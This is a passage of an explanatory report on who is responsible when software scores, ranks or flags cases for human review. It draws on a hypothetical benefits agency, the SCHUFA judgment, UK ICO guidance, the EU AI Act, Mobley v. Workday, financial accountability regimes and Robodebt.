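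In the claims agency, this kind of test would mean reviewing a sample of the claims ranked 101st to about 200th. It would find more errors per review than a random sample of all 900, because higher-ranked claims are more likely to be wrong. It would also help the manager decide whether more reviewers would be worth the money. But it would miss the errors in claims from people with lodgers if those claims ranked near the bottom.

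TD's largest gap was in clearing house payments, which no scenario covered, so the bank would have missed them even if it had tested all 40 scenarios every year. To find the gap, someone had to list every type of transaction and check which ones the software received. FinCEN found that the bank never did this for the old system. An organisation therefore needs that inventory and an occasional random sample as well as tests near the threshold. It also needs somebody to answer for the results. New York's financial regulator, for example, makes the banks it supervises certify their monitoring every year.

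### Whether anyone could have checked them

Managers can reply that staff could never have checked all these cases. The agency can review 100 claims a week, so 900 go unreviewed however they are ranked. On this view, a missed error is no more anyone's fault than an illness that a hospital might have caught by scanning every healthy person in town. This is a fair defence when critics point to a single missed claim that looks obvious in hindsight.

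Limited capacity is a less convincing reason for not monitoring every case when the organisation could have afforded more staff. TD Bank's capacity was limited mainly because executives kept it that way. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to deal with the alerts from its new system. But it spent less on this work in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Once regulators were investigating, it nearly doubled the staff in six months.

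Managers at a benefit agency, by contrast, cannot raise their own budget, but they can tell the people who set it how many errors go unnoticed at current staffing levels. If those people decide that 20 missed errors a week are acceptable, they may be right, but they are then responsible for those errors because they accepted them in advance.

Limited staffing explains why the agency does not review all 900 claims, but not why it reviews none. Ten random checks a week would take a tenth of the team's time, and fewer would be enough if the agency could wait longer for an answer. Managers also cannot assume that unflagged claims were not worth checking. The agency's figures give 750 claims a week less than a 5% chance of error, but those figures come from the same model that ranked the claims lowest. If the model is wrong about people with lodgers, managers cannot rely on it to decide whether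 those people's claims deserve a review.

A manager has a good excuse for not knowing how many errors slip through if they have never been able to find out, but a much weaker one if they could have found out for 500 a week and chose not to.

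## Where courts and regulators say the decision was made

A claimant does not gain a legal right just because a manager had no good reason for leaving unflagged claims unchecked. Many legal rights depend on a decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out when an organisation made one and who made it. If the only decision is the one an official signs, the organisation can treat everything its software did beforehand as preparation. But if a score or ranking is itself a decision, whoever produced it may have legal duties, even if an official signs something later.

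### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders and other businesses scores that predict people's behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

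OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA's score could count as such a decision.

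The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning, which includes the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automatic. The score also played a determining role in OQ's case, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Calculating the score can therefore count as the decision even if a bank employee reads the application and signs the refusal.

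The judges were also concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not use her right to learn how an automated decision about her had worked. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This closely resembles what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in moral accountability. The CJEU closed the gap by giving the duty to explain to the company that had the information, which suggests that courts can close at least some responsibility gaps without changing the technology.

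Besides giving people a right to information, the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make the automated decisions it covers only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law validly authorised such decisions, because it regulated how businesses use scores but not how companies like SCHUFA calculate them.

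It is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises this question. The phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU relied on the finding that lenders refuse "almost all" low scorers, without setting a percentage. A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of reliance, for the same reason as the 95% rate at which officers keep VioGén's ratings.

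The test gives two results for the agency with 1,000 claims a week. Reviewers correct only 30 of the 100 claims that the software flags, so a flag does not determine the outcome of a review. But the score always determines which claims staff review. Whether that selection counts as a decision would depend on how it affects claimants. The effect is probably significant if the agency stops paying them during the review, but probably not if they keep being paid and only have to send in one more bank statement.

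The agency also differs from SCHUFA because it both calculates the score and decides the claim. The CJEU described the gap as a risk where three parties are involved, and an agency that runs its own model cannot say that another organisation made the decision. The court's reasoning better fits an agency that buys scores from a supplier. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for somebody else to use.

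The judgment therefore supports the view that responsibility moves towards those who build the scoring system, but not the stronger claim that the lender has lost its responsibility. The CJEU did not excuse the lender from anything, and it was ruling on legal duties, not blame.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

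The new rules are looser than the EU's in one respect, because they let organisations make most solely automated decisions without consent, a contract or a specific law. Those conditions remain only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. In return, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision, let them give their side, let them contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask, which means a person looks at the decision again after it is made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) warns organisations not to confuse this with human involvement, which happens while they are making the decision.

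None of these safeguards apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. So an organisation that claims a member of staff always decides is also claiming that it doesn't have to provide them.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and was still consulting on it in June. It intends the guidance to inform a statutory code of practice. The draft shows how the regulator reads the law, but the final text may differ and a court could read the law differently.

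The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients into urgency categories based on their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. If nobody is meaningfully involved in that step, the ICO regards the triage as an automated decision, even though a doctor will eventually examine every patient. The ICO cautions that organisations which misidentify the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point. A hospital that relied on the doctor's later judgement would be making this mistake, because the doctor chooses the treatment after the software has already determined how long the patient waits. This fits the evidence from stroke care, where an earlier place in the queue brought earlier treatment.

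The ICO accepts that when software applies a rule, the person who set the rule can be the one who made the decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The software only applies this rule, so the decision was made by a person. This may not help the people affected, because the safeguards for automated decisions then don't apply. If a British agency had used something like the Dutch €3,000 threshold for refusing instalments, it could have argued that an official made the decision when choosing the figure, long before any parent applied.

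The argument should be harder to make when software combines many rules to assess a person. The ICO limits the exception to simple rules that involve no evaluation, and says that a system can make automated decisions without using AI or complex algorithms. This will matter for tools such as IPIC, which the Home Office describes as following rules and which is the subject of Privacy International's complaint.

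For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the authority and discretion to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take the relevant data into account

These criteria closely match the two traditional conditions for fair blame, control and knowledge. Authority and influence are forms of control, while training and data provide knowledge. It would therefore usually be fair to hold a reviewer who meets the ICO's test responsible for the decision. The list does not mention time, but the ICO describes it as non-exhaustive, and the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal could not have taken a patient's data into account. It is harder to judge whether a reviewer with 72 seconds could.

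The person has to meet the criteria for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. The claims agency could use ten random checks a week to estimate how many errors it misses, but decisions on the other 890 unflagged claims would still fail this test.

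Entering data also does not count if the system then makes the decision. The Australian aged-care assessors would therefore fail the British test, because they cannot change the funding tool's result.

The ICO does not accept that a person decided each case just because people designed the system, since designers finish their work long before the system assesses anybody and cannot influence a particular case. This position concerns only whether a person decided each case, so it is consistent with the view that responsibility moves to those who build systems and set thresholds. The organisation still has to comply with the law, and its designers may still have to explain their choices to the organisation.

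The guidance could also affect the 900 claims that go through unchecked each week. The ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effect. If the agency pays a claim because its score is low, and an official approves it in a batch of hundreds, the payment looks like a solely automated decision. Most of these claimants would be glad to be paid and never use the safeguards, but anyone paid too little would have a right to ask for a person to look at the claim.

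### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO has also looked at how organisations apply the idea of human involvement in recruitment. *Recruitment rewired*, a report published with the draft guidance, is based on evidence the ICO gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers used software to score applications, tests and interviews, mostly at an early stage and for jobs that attract many applicants.

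*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, presents evidence suggesting that hiring software did more than support employers' decisions. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Most of the employers believed that the software only supported their decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

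In one case study, software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button for each one. The successful candidates may well have received a proper human decision. Applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on how closely the manager reviewed their applications.

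The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. Reading each application for five minutes would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks at 40 hours a week. A company that bought software to avoid this work is unlikely to read every application anyway, and the applicants who lose out are mostly those with low scores.

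Because many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place or told candidates what was happening. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or apply the safeguards. It later wrote to 16 organisations, which committed to improve, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

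The employers took part voluntarily. The ICO did not audit them, say exactly how many had made this mistake or examine what happened to candidates. The findings therefore can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, which would make the findings more worrying. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they had fully automated their rejections.

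The findings seriously weaken the view that whoever signs off a decision is responsible for it. A manager's click looks the same in the records whether or not the manager read the application, and the ICO considered more than the click. The case study also shows how a moral crumple zone could form. The employer had trained the manager to review every candidate, so it could blame the manager for ignoring the training, even if nobody could have followed it in the time available. Data protection law makes the employer responsible for applying the safeguards, which gives rejected candidates a more useful party to hold responsible than one overworked manager.

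### Purpose instead of involvement in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead lists sensitive uses of AI in its Annex III, and systems intended for those uses normally count as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, and the organisations that use them also have duties. The list includes assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, some uses in recruitment, policing and immigration, and the triage of emergency patients. Lawmakers therefore treated deciding the order in which emergency patients and calls are handled as a sensitive use in its own right.

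In May 2026 the European Commission explained how it would apply the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person at the end of the process doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a European provider of one has to make that oversight possible and still meet the other requirements. A British organisation, by contrast, can fall outside the rules on automated decisions by involving a person properly.

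There is an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can avoid the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Its examples distinguish between sorting cases and judging them:

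| What the system does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Narrow procedural task, can be exempt |
| Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Can be exempt if it does not rank, hide or assess documents |
| Flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Can be exempt |
| Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Preparatory task, can be exempt |
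| Labels material as "useful" or "less useful", or gives it a score or rank | Not a narrow procedural task |
| Recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case | Not a preparatory task |

The distinction helps separate two kinds of routing that organisations often call by the same name. Sending a claim to the self-employment team because the claimant ticked "self-employed" is like sorting school applications by grade. But a claim sent to fraud investigators because it scored 87 has been judged in some way, even if nobody has made a decision about payment yet.

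A summary of a file is harder to classify. Leaving out a page or putting one document ahead of another in effect treats some material as more useful, even if no label appears on the screen. A provider could argue that a summary with links to every source only helps people search. The classification would probably depend on how selective the summary is and whether it evaluates the case.

Systems that flag people will rarely qualify for the exemption, because the Act excludes any system that profiles them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. The Commission says a customs system that assesses the risk of goods from shipment information is not profiling. A model that uses the agency's data about claimants to score claims and predict who has made an error looks much more like profiling. If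 checking for errors counts as assessing eligibility for benefits, as seems likely, the agency's system would be high-risk however carefully its reviewers worked.

The Commission also treats linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider cannot split a system into a tool that copies data from forms, another that scores the claim and a third that orders the queue, and claim an exemption for each. A procedural tool can keep its exemption only if it is separable from the rest and does not contribute to the influence on the decision. The claims agency's form-reading software might therefore fall under the high-risk rules if the score depends on it.

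This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because under the draft a contributor could not settle how the law classifies the combined system by showing that its own part was harmless. But classifying the system does not establish which contributor caused a particular error.

Judging a system by its purpose also avoids having to measure how much staff rely on it. Under the SCHUFA test or the British one, somebody has to find out whether reviewers really exercise judgement, which is difficult even with good data. Under the Act, a provider has to know whether the rules apply before selling the system, when no reviewer has used it yet. But this approach can seem unfair to careful organisations, since a good reviewer does not reduce the provider's duties. It also depends on the list in Annex III, which is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. A system used for a purpose not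 on the list can therefore rank cases with serious consequences and still fall outside these rules.

Providers themselves decide whether the exemption applies, so they have an incentive to claim it. They must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. How well this works will depend on how many assessments the authorities check.

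None of it is in effect yet. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. It was still a draft in early September, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The EU has also postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, under an agreement described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

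### The screening vendor as the employer's agent

An American case tests whether the supplier of a ranking system can be liable for the system's results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants using software from Workday. All the companies rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

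American federal law bans discrimination by employers and defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argues that companies made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. He does not need to show that Workday meant to discriminate, because his surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, intentionally or not.

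In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the case to proceed on the claim that it was an agent, as the law firm Seyfarth reported. She accepted that, on Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ICO draws a similar distinction between a fixed rule and an evaluation. Lin also found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

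In American common law, an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, and under their control. Workday is difficult to call an agent because employers cannot inspect its proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, a September 2026 essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, answers that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal never uses it. Chang argues that employers have enough control to make Workday an agent because they can end the contract, change or switch off features, audit the results and override individual rejections.

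Chang's answer is plausible as law, but it uses a much weaker idea of control than fair blame requires. A hiring manager who never opens a low-scoring application still has the right to override its rejection, as does an official who has no time to use that right. The unused right can help show that the vendor was the employer's agent, even if the manager could not realistically have done anything about a particular candidate.

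Chang would not make every software supplier liable. A company that only provides a database and doesn't score candidates would be supplying a tool, while one whose scores carry weight in hiring would be taking part in the hiring decision. As in SCHUFA, the distinction depends on how much influence the output has, and it will be hard to draw for products between these extremes.

Workday has fought the case at each stage. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim over age discrimination. According to Chang, Workday disclosed in the case that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have taken that position, although their rulings do not bind the Californian court. In March 2026 Workday asked for permission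 to appeal before trial.

In June 2026 Lin ruled on another Workday motion to dismiss. According to the law firm FMG Law, she let a disability claim proceed on the theory that the software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can be connected with illness. Another firm, Duane Morris, noted that this was not a final ruling on the merits. Mobley has therefore shown that a vendor can be sued as an agent on facts like these, but not that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. An appeals court could still reject the agent theory.

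If Mobley wins, a vendor could no longer avoid liability just because its customers made the final decision. The employers would not avoid liability either, because the same laws cover employers and their agents. The vendor and the employers would share responsibility, and their contracts would probably specify which of them pays.

### What a signature changes

The four sets of rules differ most in how much difference a careful reviewer makes:

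| Rule | What can count as the decision | Effect of careful human review |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | The score, if the lender draws strongly on it | The score may stop playing a determining role |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The score or ranking, if nobody was meaningfully involved | Takes the decision outside these rules |
| EU AI Act | The Act classifies systems by purpose and does not look for a decision | None on classification, though the Act requires oversight |
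| *Mobley v. Workday*, so far | The vendor's recommendation or rejection, as part of hiring | Undecided |

The British rules are closest to the view that the person who signs is responsible for the decision, provided that person really made it. The SCHUFA judgment, the AI Act and the Workday rulings give more support to the view that responsibility moves to those who build and configure the system. All four count against treating a signature as conclusive, since a court or regulator can examine how the decision was made or, under the AI Act, disregard the signature when classifying the system. They are also evidence against the view that no one can answer for these outcomes, because in each case lawmakers or judges found an organisation that could. However, they mostly assign duties to organisations and leave open who inside them should have acted differently.

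Data protection and discrimination law also depend on somebody complaining or a regulator investigating. These laws could help the 70 people a week whom the agency reviews unnecessarily, if they learn why it chose them. They are much less likely to uncover the 20 serious errors that the agency misses, especially when a claimant has been overpaid. The AI Act's accuracy requirements could address those errors without a complaint, but providers do not have to meet the requirements until December 2027.

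## Does naming an accountable person in advance work?

Some financial regulators hold firms responsible and also require them to state in advance which individual answers for which part of the business. If this works, an organisation that says no one can answer for cases sorted by an AI system is describing its own management failure, because it could have named someone and did not. If it doesn't work, naming people may only help a later inquiry decide whom to blame.

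### Senior managers in British finance

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis left little confidence in how regulators oversaw the financial industry. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of operations, and that a statement of responsibilities records what that person answers for.

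If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can fine the manager if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. This standard resembles the traditional conditions for fair blame, because what is reasonable depends on what the manager controlled and should have known. A manager who asked sensible questions and received false answers has a defence.

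A case at TSB, a British bank, shows how the standard applies to technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to test the supplier's assurances that it was ready. Someone responsible for a scoring model bought from a vendor is in much the same position.

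Such fines on individuals are rare, so there is little evidence on whether they deter anyone. Most firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this. Neither the fines nor the survey shows whether the regime reduced harm to customers.

Below senior managers, the regime may have become a ritual. Firms must certify every year that certain staff at this level are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's consultation drew 58 responses, mostly from firms and their trade bodies. Several respondents called the certificate a formality, and large firms described carrying out thousands of assessments. A small minority said certification supports a culture of accountability below the top. The government plans to remove the certification requirement from statute, let firms appoint some senior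 managers without prior approval, and repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities. It wants to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior functions could leave gaps in accountability or give the remaining senior managers too much responsibility.

### Guidance on AI for senior managers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), called for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who in a firm should answer for harm caused through AI. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, rejected the criticism and replied that existing rules already apply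 to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. The document contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. The FCA's examples of good practice include senior managers who take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas and seek expertise when they need it. Firms should also be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

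The FCA's examples of poor practice suggest that gaps in responsibility can be avoided. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them. When risks emerged, there was no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. On this account, the gaps arose because managers left governance until after the tools were in use, not because of the software itself. Case studies cannot show how common the problem is, but The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance.

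In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an opinion article, a partner at the law firm BCLP complains that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. The complaint is partly fair, because "reasonable steps" does not specify how many unflagged cases an operations director should check. But a fixed number would suit some firms badly, and the FCA insists that no single arrangement fits all firms.

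A review by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, for the regulator's board reveals a more serious limit. It ranks the use of AI on five levels, which Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* lists as Operator, Collaborator, Consultant, Approver and Observer. At the Operator level, AI helps when a person asks. At the Approver level, it prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps, and at the Observer level it carries out approved actions while a person monitors. Skadden, the law firm that wrote the article, says the review found that the Senior Managers Regime works effectively at the first three levels. No respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability.

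The review asked the FCA to clarify how the regime applies once decisions are spread across systems, though it did not say that the regime fails at the Approver and Observer levels. A benefits office whose software recommends an outcome for an official to sign is probably at the Approver level. When the office pays claims that nobody has read, it is closer to the Observer level. So having a person sign at the end, which organisations often describe as safe, falls just outside the range where the review vouched for the regime.

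### A yearly certificate in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services has a narrower scheme for the banks it supervises. Under its Part 504 rule, in force since January 2017, a bank's board or a senior officer must certify by 15 April each year that the bank's transaction monitoring meets the department's standards. The signatories state that they have reviewed the reports and opinions they needed from staff and vendors, and taken all necessary steps to confirm that the bank complies.

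The standards behind the certificate cover much of what goes wrong in systems that flag cases. A bank has to match its monitoring scenarios and thresholds to its risks, test the system from the incoming data to the final alerts, and keep checking whether the thresholds still make sense. It must also provide enough money and qualified staff, and identify every source of relevant data. TD Bank never made an inventory of the data sources for its old system. But its American bank had a national charter and wasn't covered by Part 504, so its failures are not evidence against the rule.

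A tougher 2015 draft threatened officers who signed a false certificate with criminal penalties. It would also have forbidden banks to weaken their monitoring because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The department left both provisions out of the final rule and instead made banks document serious weaknesses and their plans for fixing them. The ban on weakening monitoring would have stopped managers from letting a staffing budget determine the threshold without anyone noticing, as happens in the agency with 1,000 claims. But it would also have applied to a bank that raised its threshold for a good reason, because its analysts were overwhelmed by worthless alerts.

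Signing has not always made a company check first. In August 2022 the department fined the cryptocurrency business Robinhood Crypto $30 million for a range of failures. It found that the company had kept monitoring transactions by hand long after there were too many to handle that way, and had wrongly certified its compliance for 2019. The company paid the fine, even though the scheme is built around a senior person's signature. One wrong certificate is weak evidence of the rule's overall effect, though, because nobody outside a bank sees the cases where an officer refuses to sign until the monitoring is fixed.

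### Owning a batch instead of a case

The British and New York schemes name somebody for a whole area of work. Romanchuk and Bondar propose a similar role closer to the front line, in which a person answers for a batch of decisions, or for the system that produces them, rather than for each decision. They argue that, without such a role, personal responsibility becomes impossible at high volumes. They expect training or better tools to delay the problem at most, whereas making someone answer for the batch restores personal responsibility.

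The reviewer who receives 400 flagged cases a day has time to check 40 properly. As owner of the day's batch, the reviewer could check 40 cases chosen at random, then release or hold the rest. If 20 of the 400 proposed decisions were wrong, the sample would contain two of them on average. On about one day in nine it would contain none, but over a week the reviewer would almost certainly notice the problem. One person can make one properly informed decision a day about a batch, so the reviewer would again have both the authority and the capacity to decide.

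Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this requires organisations to create new structures and accept "aggregate risk". In the example, the owner who releases the batch corrects two wrong decisions and lets about 18 others stand. The owner can explain to an auditor why a 5% error rate seemed tolerable, but can't explain to one of the 18 people affected why the agency stopped their benefit. The 360 unchecked decisions would probably also count as solely automated under the UK ICO's draft guidance. Batch ownership therefore suits decisions that the organisation can reverse quickly and cheaply, but not decisions to stop a benefit that pays someone's rent.

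Their comparison with high-frequency trading suggests that a batch owner also needs an automatic stop, such as an error rate at which the batch stays on hold. Computers came to trade faster than anyone could supervise, while people remained nominally responsible. After the market disruption of May 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

### Whether accountable people check more carefully

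All these schemes assume that people behave differently if they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this for automation bias in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students did several tasks at once in a simulated flight. A computer aid helped them monitor the instruments, but it sometimes failed to announce a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Participants could discover these errors by checking the instruments themselves. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their performance afterwards.

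Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were not. This supports giving reviewers clear responsibility for what they sign, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from making them accountable for the number of cases they close.

The experiment is a limited guide to casework. The students had the correct information in front of them and only needed to look at it, whereas accountability would not have given Cigna's doctors time to look. In an earlier study of professional pilots, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but an organisation cannot produce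 that feeling just by adding a name to a form.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they cannot guess. The audience should also care more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about the outcome.

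If a supervisor questions only overrides, reviewers know that following the software's recommendation is the safe choice, so this kind of accountability could easily make them defer to it more. Having an auditor ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer had followed the recommendation, would come much closer to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe.

These studies are about people making individual decisions. They do not test whether naming a senior manager leads to better thresholds or staffing, so the evidence for that part of the argument comes mostly from cases like TSB.

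### Approval before the system goes live

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules about human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded from the available evidence that most people cannot do the oversight tasks the policies give them. The policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the human overseer when anyone objects. The overseer takes the blame, while vendors and senior officials avoid scrutiny.

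Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for a given kind of decision and show evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This places the burden on senior people while they can still decide against the system.

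His pessimism about overseers is somewhat too general, as the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County showed. But their record counts in favour of his proposal, because an agency with such evidence could present it, while an agency that planned to give reviewers 72 seconds per case would struggle to present anything similar.

Approval in advance is less useful once conditions change. A department could win approval with reviewers who had 12 minutes a case, then lose half of those reviewers in the next budget. Green's proposal therefore needs a named owner with a duty to notice such changes and reopen the question, just as the naming schemes need his evidence. The proposal is also designed for governments, so a private insurer would need some other body to approve its plans.

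### Robodebt and the owners found afterwards

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody has to answer that question in time. From 2015 to 2019 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government treated the difference as a debt unless the person could show otherwise.

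This method involved no machine learning. It removed staff who had previously checked such discrepancies and shifted the work to the people who received the letters. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, could trace responsibility because the departments had left records. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who then headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Campbell denied any intention to mislead, and Morrison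 rejected the findings against him.

The sanctions were modest. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had left, and those who remained received sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotions. Holmes had also referred people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it, then announced in February 2025 that it would. Taxpayers funded most of the refunds and compensation.

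Robodebt is strong evidence that responsibility can still be traced in a large automated system, because an inquiry with legal powers could identify who knew what, and when. But it is weak evidence that naming someone in advance is enough, because Australian law already made each department's head responsible for running the department. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who understood what was wrong, raised her concerns with senior management in 2017 but had no power to stop the scheme. The inquiry's findings came eight years after the Cabinet proposal.

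### Five owners in the claims agency

The agency with 1,000 claims a week could divide responsibility before anything went wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how a code for companies that build general-purpose AI models does this. The code separates owning a risk from overseeing, monitoring and independently checking it, and it requires companies to give the people in those roles staff, money and information. A benefits office has little in common with these companies, but the people it makes responsible would also need resources to carry out their duties.

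The division might look like this:

| Part of the system | Owner | Power they need | Evidence they must see | Failure they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Head of data | To change, restrict or withdraw the model, and to get test results from the vendor | Errors found and missed for each type of claim | The model ranks a type of error too low, and they knew or could have found out |
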